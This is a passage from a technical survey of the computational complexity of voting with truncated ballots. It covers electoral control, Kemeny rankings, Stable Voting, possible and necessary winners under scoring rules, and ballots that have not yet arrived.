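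The success rates also depend on generous assumptions. The chair could add or delete a number of voters or candidates equal to a third of the electorate, and a chair with that much power could often succeed without an algorithm. Uniformly random ballots also produce close races, whose results are easy to change. When voters fell into two large groups with shared ballots, the highest success rate for deleting voters dropped from 97% to 39% under fallback voting and from 100% to 42% under Bucklin voting. The random list lengths are also unrealistic, since real voters rarely rank half of a large field.

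These objections concern how often control is possible, and they don't make NP-hardness a better protection. With ten candidates, the chair has only 1,024 possible sets of candidates to keep in the race. A computer can quickly count the ballots for every set, so the hardness of deleting candidates offers no protection in an election of ordinary size. The chair's main difficulty is finding out how people will vote, which the model assumes the chair already knows.

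## Pairwise majorities and the Kemeny ranking

Scoring rules, elimination counts and Bucklin voting all depend on where a candidate stands on each ballot. Another family of rules uses only head-to-head contests. These rules need no further convention once unranked candidates count as tied below the listed ones. However, truncation changes how the votes in each contest add up, and some results for complete rankings depend on how they add up.

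### Ties in an odd electorate

N(a, b) is the number of voters who prefer a to b, and the *margin* of a over b is N(a, b) − N(b, a). If all n voters submit complete rankings, N(a, b) + N(b, a) = n, as Baumeister and colleagues note, so the margin equals 2N(a, b) − n. The margin therefore has the same parity as n, so there are no pairwise ties when n is odd. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) explains that when voters have different weights, the total weight replaces n.

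A voter who lists neither a nor b expresses no preference between them. The margin between a and b is therefore odd exactly when an odd number of ballots list at least one of them, and this number can differ from pair to pair. Suppose one voter lists only a, another only b and a third only c. In each pair, one voter prefers the first candidate, one prefers the second and one has no preference, so all three pairs tie even though the number of voters is odd.

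This has little practical effect in a large election. *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) ignores head-to-head ties because they are extremely unlikely there, and an even number of voters can tie even with complete rankings. Ties are more likely to matter in a small body. Ordinary Copeland voting gives half a point for a tie, whereas Copeland⁰, the rule for which extension bribery is hard even when additions are free, gives none. The two rules always agree when an odd number of voters submit complete rankings, but they can elect different candidates when ballots are truncated. A tie can also rule out a Gehrlein-stable committee, whose members must each beat every outsider.

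### Changing one margin by one vote

Truncated ballots also allow finer control over the margins. Take the candidates a, b, c₁, …, cₘ and two ballots:

- a > b > c₁ > … > cₘ
- cₘ > … > c₁, with a and b unranked

The two voters disagree about every pair among c₁, …, cₘ and about whether a and b are better than these candidates, so their votes in these contests cancel out. Only the first voter has a preference between a and b. Together, the ballots raise the margin of a over b by one and leave every other margin unchanged.

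With complete rankings, the second voter must also order a and b. *Stable Voting is PSPACE-Complete* (Dickey, Psomas and Terzoglou, 2026) includes the corresponding construction for complete rankings in an appendix. There, the second ballot ends with a > b, and the margin rises by two. Margins from complete rankings must be all even or all odd, and any such margins are possible by a theorem of Bernard Debord, restated in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022). Truncated ballots can produce any whole-number margins.

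For example, a can beat b by 1 while b beats c by 2 and c beats a by 3. Twelve ballots are enough to produce these margins: one a > b > c and one bullet vote for c; two b > c > a and two bullet votes for a; and three c > a > b and three bullet votes for b. Complete rankings cannot produce them, because their margins are either all odd or all even.

### Winning votes and margins

When majorities form a cycle, many rules compare the strength of the defeats, which can be measured by the margin or by *winning votes*, the number of voters on the winning side. With complete rankings, N(a, b) equals half the sum of n and the margin, so both measures put the defeats in the same order. The two orders may differ when ballots are truncated.

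Suppose two voters list a > b > c, one lists b > c > a, three list c > a > b and three list only b.

| Defeat | Result | Winning votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 5 to 4 | 5 | 1 |
| b over c | 6 to 3 | 6 | 3 |
| c over a | 4 to 2 | 4 | 2 |

A simple rule elects the candidate whose worst defeat is the weakest. Each candidate here has one defeat. If we measure defeats by margin, b's defeat by a is the weakest, so b wins. If we measure them by winning votes, a's defeat by c is the weakest, so a wins.

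The two measures disagree because three voters list only b and so express no preference between a and c. Using margins amounts to splitting each of these votes equally between a and c, which turns c's 4 to 2 win into 5.5 to 3.5. Average scoring in the Borda count makes the same assumption, which suits voters who are indifferent. Winning votes are easier to justify if the three voters do have an opinion about a and c that they left off the ballot. Five of the nine voters prefer a to b, and that majority remains however the three complete their ballots, but c's win over a could be reversed. If all three put a second, a beats c by 5 to 4 and wins both contests. If all three put c second, c beats a by 7 to 2, and b wins by either measure.

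Maximin elects the candidate whose lowest support in any pairwise comparison is highest. Here the lowest support is 2 for a, 4 for b and 3 for c, so b wins. With complete rankings, maximin always agrees with the other two rules.

### The Kemeny ranking

John Kemeny proposed in 1959 that the outcome of a vote should be the ranking closest to the voters' rankings. The *Kendall tau distance* between two complete rankings is the number of pairs of candidates that they order differently. A *Kemeny ranking* has the smallest total distance to the ballots, and its first candidate can serve as the winner.

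If the outcome places a above b, every voter who prefers b to a adds one to the total distance. Each pair therefore adds at least the smaller of N(a, b) and N(b, a), whatever the outcome. If the outcome ranks the pair against the majority, the pair adds that amount plus the margin. Minimizing the total distance thus means minimizing the sum of the margins of the pairs ranked against the majority.

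Finding a Kemeny ranking is the *weighted feedback arc set problem*. Each candidate is a point, and each majority is an arrow from the winner to the loser, weighted by the margin. The problem is to find the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose reversal leaves no cycle. In the nine-voter example, reversing the arrow from a to b, which has weight 1, gives the ranking b > c > a. The smaller sides of the three contests add up to 4 + 3 + 2 = 9, and the reversal adds 1, so the total distance is 10.

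The calculation also works for truncated ballots if a pair that a voter leaves tied adds the same amount, possibly zero, to every ranking's distance from the ballots. The Kemeny ranking then depends on margins, not on winning votes.

### Three complete rankings

With m candidates there are m! possible rankings, and John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed in 1989 that finding the best one is NP-hard. *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (Dwork, Kumar and colleagues, 2001) applied the problem to combining results from a small number of search engines, which act as the voters. It proved that the problem remains NP-hard for every fixed even number of voters from four upward, and left open the case of three. With two voters the problem is easy, because either voter's ranking is optimal.

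Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard even with three voters. Peters (2026) proved this in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, settling a question that had been open for 25 years with a reduction that an AI model found. Madarasi (2026) proved the same result independently in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*. In the hard elections that both proofs construct, every pairwise contest is decided by two votes to one.

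Hardness was more difficult to prove for odd numbers of voters. In the feedback arc set problem, most pairs of points usually have no arrow between them, and a missing arrow corresponds to a tie. An even number of complete rankings can produce ties, so a reduction can give every arrow a margin of two and every other pair a margin of zero. With an odd number, every pair has an arrow, and a proof has to keep the unwanted arrows from affecting the answer. Whether the feedback arc set problem is hard when every pair has an arrow was an open question from 1992 to 2006. Before 2026, the smallest odd number of voters for which hardness had been proved was seven, in a 2019 paper by Georg Bachmeier and colleagues. A hardness result for n voters extends to n + 2, because adding a ranking and its exact reverse changes no margin.

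Peters reduces from the *max-cut problem*, the task of dividing a graph's vertices into a left and a right side so that as many edges as possible run between the two sides.

1. Each vertex becomes six blocks of candidates, A to F. Earlier letters beat later ones, except that D beats A, E beats B and F beats C.
2. These majorities contain three cycles with no arrow in common, so every ranking of the blocks overrules at least three of them. Only the orders ABCDEF and DAEBFC overrule exactly three. The first puts the vertex on the left, the second on the right.
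3. Each edge of the graph becomes two more candidates. One costs less to place if at least one end of the edge is on the left, and the other if at least one end is on the right.
4. Both savings are possible only if the ends are on different sides, so a cheapest ranking reveals a largest cut.

Three voters who order the blocks AEFBCD, BDFACE and CDEABF produce all the majorities in step 1 by two votes to one.

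Madarasi also shows that, for three complete rankings, checking whether a proposed ranking is optimal is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a given candidate comes first in some Kemeny ranking is complete for Θ₂ᵖ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with one batch of queries to a solver for NP problems.

These problems become easy if more than two thirds of the voters support every pairwise majority. With n voters, a cycle of three majorities (a beats b, b beats c, c beats a) would then need more than 2n supporting votes in total. But each voter's ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so there are at most 2n such votes. Without cycles, the majorities form the Kemeny ranking.

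### Few voters and short lists

Complete rankings are a special case of truncated ballots, so the hardness result for three voters also applies to truncated ballots. It still holds if every voter must leave someone out, because we can add two new candidates whom nobody lists. They rank last and don't affect the order of the others.

With truncated ballots, the hardness proof for five voters would have been simple even in 2001. It could take four complete rankings from a hard election, add a new candidate z at the end of each, and have a fifth voter list only z. This voter is indifferent among the original candidates, so the margins between them stay even although the number of voters is odd.

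Finding a Kemeny ranking is as easy with two truncated ballots as with two complete ones. With truncated ballots, x has a majority over y when at least one voter prefers x and neither prefers y. Such majorities can't form a cycle, because both voters would have to be indifferent among all the candidates in it, but each majority needs at least one voter with a preference. Some ranking therefore agrees with every majority.

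List length matters too, but only in combination with the number of voters. If three voters list at most five candidates each, the ballots name at most 15 candidates in total. The unlisted candidates can go last in any order, and a computer can rank the 15 quickly. So elections with three voters are hard only when the lists are long.

With many voters, ballots that list at most two candidates are enough to make finding a Kemeny ranking NP-hard. Any directed graph with at most one arrow between any two points can be turned into an election whose candidates are the points. For each arrow from x to y, one voter lists x > y. Other voters cast bullet votes until every candidate appears on the same number of ballots, D. A candidate x is preferred to y on all D ballots that list x, except any that list y above x. The margin of x over y is therefore 1 if there is an arrow from x to y and 0 if there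 is no arrow between them, so a Kemeny ranking solves the feedback arc set problem for the graph.

If voters had to rank every candidate, producing the same graph would require long ballots and an even number of them. Short lists therefore don't make Kemeny rankings easy to compute in general. The rankings are easy to compute in a public election because there are few candidates.

### If silence gives no information

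So far, omitting x has meant ranking it below every listed candidate. Suppose instead that a ballot gives information only about the pairs it orders, and that three voters submit a > b, b > c and c > a. Any two of these votes fit into one ranking (a > b > c satisfies the first two), so the distance between them is zero, but no ranking satisfies all three.

If the same three ballots are read as truncated lists, with the missing candidate ranked last, they become a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Any two of these rankings disagree on two pairs. Complete rankings at distance zero from each other are identical, so that case requires no computation.

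The three-vote example generalizes to any directed graph with at most one arrow between any two points. For each arrow from x to y, one voter ranks x over y and states no other preference. Any two votes fit into a common ranking, because two arrows form a cycle only if they run in opposite directions between the same points. The number of votes that an outcome overrules equals the number of arrows it reverses. Finding the best outcome is therefore NP-hard even when every two votes are at distance zero.

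The two-thirds guarantee also depends on how unranked candidates are treated. In the cycle above, every voter who states a preference about a pair is on the winning side, so even unanimous support among those voters doesn't prevent a cycle. If unranked candidates are tied last, a cycle among three candidates is impossible when every majority has support from more than two thirds of the voters with a preference on that pair. Restricted to three candidates, a truncated ballot is a complete ranking, a bullet vote or empty. A complete ranking agrees with at most two of the cycle's three majorities and opposes the rest, a bullet vote agrees with one and opposes one, and an empty ballot states no preference. Across the three pairs, at most two thirds of the stated preferences therefore agree with the cycle, so at least one of its majorities has no more than two-thirds support.

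Computing a Kemeny ranking is hard even with two voters if they may state arbitrary sets of preferences. The proof starts from a directed graph and places a separate new candidate z in the middle of each arrow from x to y. One voter states all the preferences x over z, and the other states all the preferences z over y. Together, their preferences form the original graph with each arrow split in two, and splitting the arrows doesn't change how many an outcome must reverse.

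*Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* (Brandenburg, Gleißner and Hofmeier, 2011) uses a stricter distance, measured from the outcome to the nearest complete ranking that satisfies all the voter's stated preferences. Suppose the outcome is c > x > a, and a voter states only a over c. The outcome reverses one stated preference, but the distance is 2, because any complete ranking with a above c must also disagree with the outcome about the order of x and at least one of a and c. For a truncated ballot with ties at the end, the two distances are equal, because the unranked candidates can be put in the same order as in the outcome.

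Under this distance, the problem is NP-complete for two voters even if one of them ranks all the candidates. The other voter's preferences consist of many separate chains of twelve candidates each, with nothing known about the order between chains. The complete ranking is itself a Kemeny ranking, so the difficulty lies entirely in computing its distance from the other voter's preferences.

| Number of voters | Complete rankings | Truncated ballots, ties at the end | Partial preferences, nearest completion |
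|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| 2 | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| 3 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The last column describes one complete ranking together with a set of separate chains, the case examined in *Ranking chain sum orders* (2016), rather than two ordinary short lists. The problem is NP-complete when chains may have twelve or more candidates, but solvable in polynomial time if no chain has more than two or if the number of chains is bounded. It is also easy for a single list with nothing known about the other candidates, which consists of one chain and many isolated candidates. Each isolated candidate can go into the gap in the list where it disagrees least with the complete ranking, and these choices are compatible with one another.

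### Which fast algorithms survive truncation

In *Computing Kemeny Rankings, Parameterized by the Average KT-Distance*, Betzler, Fellows and colleagues review fixed-parameter algorithms for complete rankings and mention that they extended some of these algorithms to ballots with ties and to incomplete ballots.

| Parameter | Complete rankings | Unranked candidates tied last | Unlisted pairs unknown |
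|---|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates, m | about 2ᵐ·m²·n steps | same algorithm | same algorithm |
| Total distance of the best outcome, k | about 1.53ᵏ + m²·n steps | fixed-parameter tractable | fixed-parameter tractable |
| Largest distance between two ballots, d | fixed-parameter tractable | depends on how ties count | NP-hard at d = 0 |

The entries for unknown pairs count only the stated preferences that an outcome reverses, not the distance to the nearest completion.

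The algorithm for few candidates finds the best order for every subset of candidates, starting with the smallest. It uses only the numbers N(a, b), which are just as easy to count on truncated ballots. This algorithm is the most useful result for public elections. In *Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Computing Kemeny Scores*, Bredereck (2009) computed exact rankings for sports results and web searches with up to 30 candidates, and the number of votes hardly affected the running time.

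The algorithm for a small total distance k works because each disputed pair, with at least one voter on each side, adds at least one to the total. There are therefore at most k such pairs, and the algorithm can try both orders of each. For every other pair on which some voter has a preference, the outcome can follow that preference. This still works when unranked candidates are tied last. If x is never below y and is sometimes above it, then x does at least as well as y against every other candidate, so an optimal outcome places x above y.

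If unlisted pairs are unknown, undisputed preferences can form cycles, as in the three-vote example. The problem then becomes a feedback arc set problem with budget k, which Jianer Chen and colleagues showed to be fixed-parameter tractable in 2008. The running time grows faster with k than for complete rankings. Bredereck lowered the base of the exponential term for complete rankings from 1.53 to 1.5079, but in an election with thousands of voters, k is far too large for the algorithms for either complete or partial rankings.

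A third group of algorithms relies on ballots being similar. For complete rankings, let d be the average number of pairs on which two ballots disagree, rounded up. Betzler and colleagues prove that every candidate's position in an optimal ranking is less than d places from its average position on the ballots, so at most 4d candidates can occupy any given position. Their algorithm builds the ranking from the top, tries these candidates at each position and takes about 16ᵈ steps times a polynomial in the input size.

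If unlisted pairs are unknown, the argument fails because a candidate has no position on a ballot that omits it. No other algorithm can replace it unless P = NP, because the problem is hard even when all distances, and hence their average, are zero.

With ties, the answer depends on whether a pair counts toward the distance when one voter orders it and the other leaves it tied. If it does not count, any two ballots that each list at most two alternatives disagree on at most four pairs. But such ballots can reproduce any graph, so the problem is NP-hard even when d is 4.

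If a pair that one ballot orders and another leaves tied adds one to the distance between them, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable for truncated ballots. When one voter leaves u candidates unranked and another ranks one of them, that candidate alone adds at least u − 1 to the distance between their ballots. So if no distance exceeds d, either all voters omit the same candidates or nobody omits more than d + 1. Candidates whom everyone omits can go last, which leaves a problem with complete rankings. Otherwise the ballots are nearly complete, and the argument about positions still works. The algorithm doesn't help, however, when each voter lists two or three names and the lists differ.

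### Stable Voting

*Stable Voting* and *Simple Stable Voting* are rules by Wesley Holliday and Eric Pacuit that use the order of the margins. The simple version goes through all ordered pairs of candidates, from the largest margin to the smallest, and elects x from the first pair (x, y) where x would win if y were removed from the election. The winner without y is found by applying the same rule to the smaller election.

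In the nine-voter example, the largest margin is b's 3 over c, but without c, a beats b. The next largest is c's 2 over a, but without a, b beats c. The third is a's 1 over b, but without b, c beats a. The negative margins follow, beginning with b's −1 against a. Without a, b beats c, so b wins. Stable Voting also requires that x have no defeat left after one deletes the weakest defeat in every cycle. Only b meets this condition here, so b still wins.

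Working through the smaller elections takes exponential time, which limits computation to about 25 to 30 candidates in practice. Dickey and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given candidate wins is *PSPACE-complete* under both rules. PSPACE contains every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, so it includes all of NP and coNP.

The reduction starts from logical formulas in which some variables are quantified by "there exists" and others by "for all". Removing one of two candidates corresponds to setting a variable to true or false. The order of the margins determines whether one of the two choices must be favorable or both must be.

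The proof doesn't depend on tied margins. In the elections it constructs, every pair has a winner and no two victories have the same margin. The margins are initially 1, 2, 3 and so on, which complete rankings can't produce because they make the margins either all odd or all even. Dickey and colleagues therefore double every margin, which makes them all even and keeps their order. Truncated ballots could produce the original margins directly, but the problem is just as hard when every voter ranks every candidate.

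## Who could still win once the lists are completed

The rules described so far leave unranked candidates unranked. One can also assume that the voter has yet to rank them, and work out who could win once every ballot is complete.

In *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, Konczak and Lang introduced possible winners, who win under at least one completion of the ballots, and necessary winners, who win under every completion. A tie for first place counts as a win. Konczak and Lang think this approach suits voters who have a complete ranking that others know only in part, rather than voters who refuse to compare some candidates. If every ballot is already complete, the possible and necessary winners are the same as the actual winners.

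### Highest and lowest scores

In the earlier Borda election, four voters list only a and three list b > c > a, with d as the fourth candidate. Pessimistic and optimistic scoring give the lowest and highest totals each candidate can have once the ballots are complete. Candidate a always has 15 points and b has between 9 and 17, while c can reach at most 14 and d at most 8, so c and d can't win. Both a and b are possible winners, but neither is a necessary winner. If two of a's supporters put d second, b can reach at most 15 points, so a becomes a necessary winner, though b may tie.

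With truncated ballots, a candidate is a necessary winner under a scoring rule exactly when the candidate's lowest possible total is at least as high as every rival's highest possible total. These two totals can occur together, because on a ballot that omits both candidates, the rival can take the next free position and the candidate the last one. If voters instead report an *arbitrary partial order*, meaning any consistent set of pairwise preferences, the positions of two candidates can depend on each other. Checking for a necessary winner then requires completing each ballot in the way that gives the rival the largest lead over the candidate, which also takes polynomial time.

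Finding possible winners is harder. Contrary to what Konczak and Lang believed, comparing a candidate's highest total with each rival's lowest total is not enough, because the rivals must share the free positions. Suppose three of seven voters list only p, two list a > b and two list b > a. In a Borda count with these three candidates, p has 6 points under every completion, and a and b have at least 6 each, so p passes the test. But each ballot listing only p must also give one point to a or b, so at least one of those two beats p.

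Later papers corrected the mistake and had completed a classification by 2012. *The Complexity of Determining the Necessary and Possible Top-k Winners* (Imber and Kimelfeld, 2020) summarizes it. The classification covers *pure* scoring rules, whose scoring vector for m + 1 candidates is the vector for m candidates with one score inserted. With arbitrary partial orders, finding possible winners takes polynomial time for plurality and anti-plurality voting and is NP-complete for every other pure rule. Finding necessary winners takes polynomial time for all pure rules.

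The problem becomes hard even for plurality when several candidates can be successful. Imber and Kimelfeld prove that deciding whether a candidate could finish among the top k is NP-complete for every pure rule when k is part of the input. For plurality, their proof turns a graph into an election with a voter and a candidate for each vertex, plus a candidate x who is last on every ballot but wins ties. Each voter's first choice must be the candidate for the voter's own vertex or for a neighboring one. The ballots can then be completed with at most k other candidates ahead of x if and only if some k vertices form a dominating set. This construction does not work with truncated ballots, because any list with at least one name already determines the voter's first choice.

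### Between manipulation and arbitrary partial orders

Coalitional manipulation is the special case of truncated ballots in which every ballot is either complete or empty. Truncated ballots are themselves a special case of partial orders. Baumeister and colleagues point out that any hardness result for manipulation therefore applies to truncated ballots, and any algorithm for arbitrary partial orders works for them.

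| Rule | Manipulation | Truncated ballots | Arbitrary partial orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, anti-plurality | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Single transferable vote, maximin, Copeland, ranked pairs, Borda | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| k-approval, k ≥ 2 | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Bucklin, voting trees | polynomial | open in 2012 | NP-hard |

*Voting trees* are knockout tournaments of head-to-head contests, and *k-approval* gives one point to each of a voter's top k candidates. The outer columns determine the middle one in the first two rows but not in the last two, and k-approval needed a new algorithm. Plurality with a runoff between the top two candidates belongs in the first row if a tie counts as a win, and in the last row if the candidate must win alone.

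The hierarchy also covers rules whose winner is hard to compute even from complete rankings, such as Kemeny's. For these rules, finding possible winners is at least as hard as computing the winner from complete rankings, so truncation isn't the source of the difficulty. Under scoring rules, finding possible winners from truncated ballots is the same problem as extension bribery with optimistic scoring and free additions.

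Possible Condorcet winners can be found in polynomial time even when ballots are arbitrary partial orders. It is enough to check the completion in which each voter ranks the candidate as high as their stated preferences allow, because this gives the candidate the best result against every rival at once. The order of the rivals among themselves doesn't affect whether the candidate beats them all, but it does affect the rivals' scores under maximin and Copeland.

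The hardness results for manipulation involve only complete and empty ballots, so they don't settle the case where every voter submits a short list. According to Han, Marian and Xia in *Determining Winners in Elections with Absent Votes*, Manel Ayadi and colleagues proved in 2019 that finding possible winners under the single transferable vote is NP-hard even if every ballot lists exactly two names.

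Nearly complete ballots are the other extreme. *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information* (Dey and Misra, 2016) measures incompleteness by the number of pairs whose order a ballot leaves undetermined. A voter who omits two candidates leaves one such pair, and a voter who omits three leaves three. Finding possible winners under Borda, maximin, Bucklin and Copeland⁰ takes polynomial time if each ballot has at most one undetermined pair, and therefore if no voter omits more than two candidates.

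For the ordinary Copeland rule, which gives half a point for a tie, deciding whether an alternative could still win is NP-complete even if no ballot leaves more than one pair undetermined. Dey and Misra proved this for pairs anywhere in the ranking, but it also holds for truncated ballots, where the pair comes last. Copeland depends only on the margins, so one can move each pair to the end of its ballot and add complete rankings to restore the other margins.

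Under Bucklin voting, as noted earlier, lists of at least ⌊m/2⌋ + 1 names settle the outcome. Baumeister and colleagues state that ⌈m/2⌉ names are enough to guarantee a necessary winner, but this is one too few when m is even. Suppose there are four candidates and two voters, who list a > b and c > d. Then a and c win if each voter puts the other's favorite third, but b and d win if each puts the other's second choice third, so no candidate is a necessary winner.

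### Filling the free places with a network flow

Baumeister and colleagues solve the problem for k-approval by turning it into a *maximum flow problem*, where the aim is to send as much as possible from a source to a sink through a network of pipes with limited capacities. Their algorithm decides whether p is a possible winner as follows.

1. If a ballot leaves p unranked and lists fewer than k names at the top, put p in the next free position. This is the best position for p, and it also keeps a rival out of it.
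2. Count the points that each candidate is certain to get. If a rival has more than p, then p can't win.
3. Connect the source to each rival by a pipe whose capacity is p's total minus the rival's. This is the number of points the rival can still gain without overtaking p.
4. Connect each rival to every ballot that leaves the rival unranked, with capacity 1, because a ballot can give a candidate only one point.
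5. Connect each ballot to the sink, with a capacity equal to the number of top-k places still free on that ballot.

Candidate p is a possible winner exactly when a maximum flow through the network fills every edge into the sink. Since all capacities are whole numbers, some maximum flow consists of whole units, and each unit represents placing one rival in one free position.

Suppose six voters use 2-approval with the candidates p, a, b and c. The fifth voter also ranks c last, which makes the ballot doubly truncated.

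| Voter | Ballot | Certain points after step 1 | Free places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a > b > {p, c} | a, b | 0 |
| 2 | a > c > {p, b} | a, c | 0 |
| 3 | b > c > {p, a} | b, c | 0 |
| 4 | a > {p, b, c} | a, p | 0 |
| 5 | p > {a, b} > c | p | 1 |
| 6 | p > {a, b, c} | p | 1 |

Candidates p and a have three certain points each, and b and c have two each. The algorithm therefore has to fill two places without giving any points to a or more than one point to either b or c. The table omits ballots without free places because they can't receive any flow.

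| Pipe | Capacity | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| source to a | 0 | 0 |
| source to b | 1 | 1 |
| source to c | 1 | 1 |
| a to ballot 5 | 1 | 0 |
| b to ballot 5 | 1 | 1 |
| a to ballot 6 | 1 | 0 |
| b to ballot 6 | 1 | 0 |
| c to ballot 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ballot 5 to sink | 1 | 1 |
| ballot 6 to sink | 1 | 1 |

Both pipes into the sink are full. Voter 5 puts b second, voter 6 puts c second, and all four candidates tie with three points, so p is a possible winner. Assigning the places carelessly could miss this solution. If b goes on ballot 6 first, no candidate can take second place on ballot 5, because a can't gain any points and c is last there. A flow algorithm corrects this by moving b to ballot 5 and putting c on ballot 6.

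If voter 6 also ranks c last, the pipe from c to ballot 6 disappears. Only b could then fill the two places, but b can gain only one point, so the maximum flow drops to 1. p can't win, even though no rival has more certain points than p.

The method works because unranked candidates can take the free places independently. With arbitrary partial orders, moving one candidate into the top k may require moving another there too, and the network cannot represent that requirement.

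Kenig (2018), in *The Complexity of the Possible Winner Problem over Partitioned Preferences*, considers voters who sort the candidates into groups and rank the groups but not their members. For example, an employer might rank applicants by level of education. The problem remains easy for every rule with only two different scores, because on each ballot at most one group lies partly inside and partly outside the top k, and its members compete for the remaining places as unranked candidates do in the case above. Kenig proves that the problem is NP-hard for scoring rules with at least four different scores.

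### When a missing candidate could go anywhere

People who have seen only some of the year's films can rank those, but they might like one of the others more. In *The Complexity of Possible Winners on Partial Chains*, Chakraborty and Kolaitis (2020) study such ballots, called *partial chains*, which put some candidates in strict order and give no information about the rest.

| Scoring rule | Arbitrary partial orders | Partial chains | Truncated ballots |
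|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality, anti-plurality | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| k-approval, k ≥ 2 | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |
| (2, 1, …, 1, 0) | NP-complete | NP-complete | polynomial |
| (2, …, 2, 1, …, 1, 0, …, 0), with more than one 2 or 0 | NP-complete | NP-complete | open in 2020 |
| Borda | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Partial chains are therefore as hard as arbitrary partial orders for every pure scoring rule. The proof for 2-approval is a reduction from *three-dimensional matching*. An instance has q elements of each of three kinds, x, y and z, and a collection of triples with one element of each kind. The problem is to choose q triples that together contain every element exactly once.

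1. Each element becomes a candidate. There is also a candidate p, whose victory is in question, an extra candidate d, and a filler who can't win.
2. For each triple, one voter ranks x first and y second, followed by everyone else except z and d, whom the voter leaves out.
3. Other voters, with complete rankings, adjust the totals. If z and d go below x and y on every ballot in step 2, then each x and each y is one point ahead of p, each z is one point behind p, and d is q points behind.

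The score of p is the same under every completion, so every x has to lose a point. An x loses a point only on a ballot where both z and d go above it, which also pushes y out of the top two. This must happen on exactly q ballots, because each of the q x's needs one and d can gain only q points. Each z can gain only one point, so these ballots involve q different z's. No further points can go to d or any z, so each y must lose its point on one of the same ballots. The q triples for these ballots therefore contain every element exactly once.

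If the same ballots were truncated lists, z and d would go below the listed candidates, so x and y would keep their points under every completion. On a partial chain, unranked candidates can push two listed candidates down together, which lets a single ballot represent a triple. No ballot in the construction omits more than two candidates, so the difficulty doesn't come from a large amount of missing information.

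Chakraborty and Kolaitis also report hardness for truncated ballots under broad families of rules with three or more scores. As written, their proof doesn't work for Borda. Each incomplete ballot leaves one triple unranked, and the triple's members receive 2, 1 and 0 points in some order. An element that belongs to f triples may receive at most 2(f − 1) points from these ballots if it is an x, f + 1 if it is a y and 1 if it is a z.

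The reduction would give the wrong answer for the triples (x₁, y₁, z₂), (x₁, y₂, z₂), (x₂, y₂, z₂) and (x₁, y₂, z₁). No two of them together contain all six elements, but the completions y₁ > x₁ > z₂, y₂ > x₁ > z₂, y₂ > z₂ > x₂ and x₁ > z₁ > y₂ respect all the limits. Borda's entry in the table is still correct because it follows from the hardness of manipulation.

Partial chains also arise when new candidates appear after the voters have ranked the others. Lang gives an example in *Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* with 12 voters under plurality. Candidates a, b and c have five, four and three first places. A newcomer, y, loses all ties, and other ties go to the earlier letter. If two or three of a's supporters prefer y, b can win. But c can't win, because a and b would have to lose five votes between them, and y would then win with five. With two newcomers, those five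 votes could split 3 to 2, and c could win on the tie-break. If unranked candidates had to go below the ranked ones, a would be certain to win.

Lang notes that when voters rank only the candidates they know, nearly every candidate is usually a possible winner, so identifying the possible winners does little to predict the outcome. An alternative is to estimate the share of possible ballot completions in which each candidate wins. Computing this share exactly is hard, but random sampling gives good estimates for some rules. The share is a sensible forecast only if all completions are about equally likely.

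### Ballots that have not arrived

The results of New York City's 2021 primary took a month to establish, largely because of absentee ballots. Han and colleagues ask whether t missing ballots could make candidate p win. The known ballots are truncated and stay that way, and the missing ones may be truncated too. In one version of the problem every list has exactly ℓ names, and in the other it has at most L, where ℓ and L are constants of at least 2. With complete rankings, the problem is the same as coalitional manipulation.

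For the single transferable vote, maximin and Copeland, the results are as follows.

| What is fixed | Complete rankings | Short lists |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Number of missing ballots | NP-complete with one (single transferable vote) or two (maximin, Copeland) | polynomial |
| Number of candidates | polynomial | polynomial |

Han and colleagues present the last row as another difference from complete rankings, for which they say the problem remains hard even with few candidates. But this is true only when votes have different weights, as they note in their survey of earlier work.

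The polynomial algorithms try every combination of missing ballots. With m candidates there are roughly m^L possible lists, so t missing ballots have at most about m^(tL) combinations. If each voter lists exactly two of 20 candidates, there are 380 possible lists, and three missing ballots have about 55 million combinations. A single ballot that ranks all 20 candidates can be filled in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

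The algorithm soon becomes impractical because t is in the exponent. Ten missing ballots have about 6 × 10²⁵ combinations. If the number of candidates is fixed instead, only the number of copies of each list matters, but four candidates, two names per list and 100 missing ballots still give about 5 × 10¹⁴ cases.

The hardness proof for the single transferable vote shows why the number of missing ballots matters. It reduces from exact cover with q elements and q three-element sets, where each element belongs to three sets. The constructed election has q/3 missing ballots, so their number grows with q.

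1. Candidate p has 12q first places and the main rival w has 12q − 1. If either drops out, the other receives that candidate's votes and wins the election.
2. Each element has a candidate with 12q − 2 first places. These ballots list w next.
3. Each set has two candidates, s and s′, who start with equal scores. The candidates for the sets have the fewest votes, so one from each pair drops out in the first q rounds.
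4. If s drops out, each element in the set receives two votes. If s′ drops out, these elements receive nothing, and two votes go to an additional candidate d.
5. Ties go against s′, so s′ drops out unless a missing ballot supports it.

Suppose the missing ballots support s′ for q/3 sets that cover every element exactly once. Each element's candidate then has 12q votes, and d also reaches 12q because s′ has dropped out for the other 2q/3 sets. Candidate w is last with 12q − 1 votes and drops out, so p wins. If some element is not covered, its candidate has only 12q − 2 votes and drops out before w. Its votes go to w, who then beats p.

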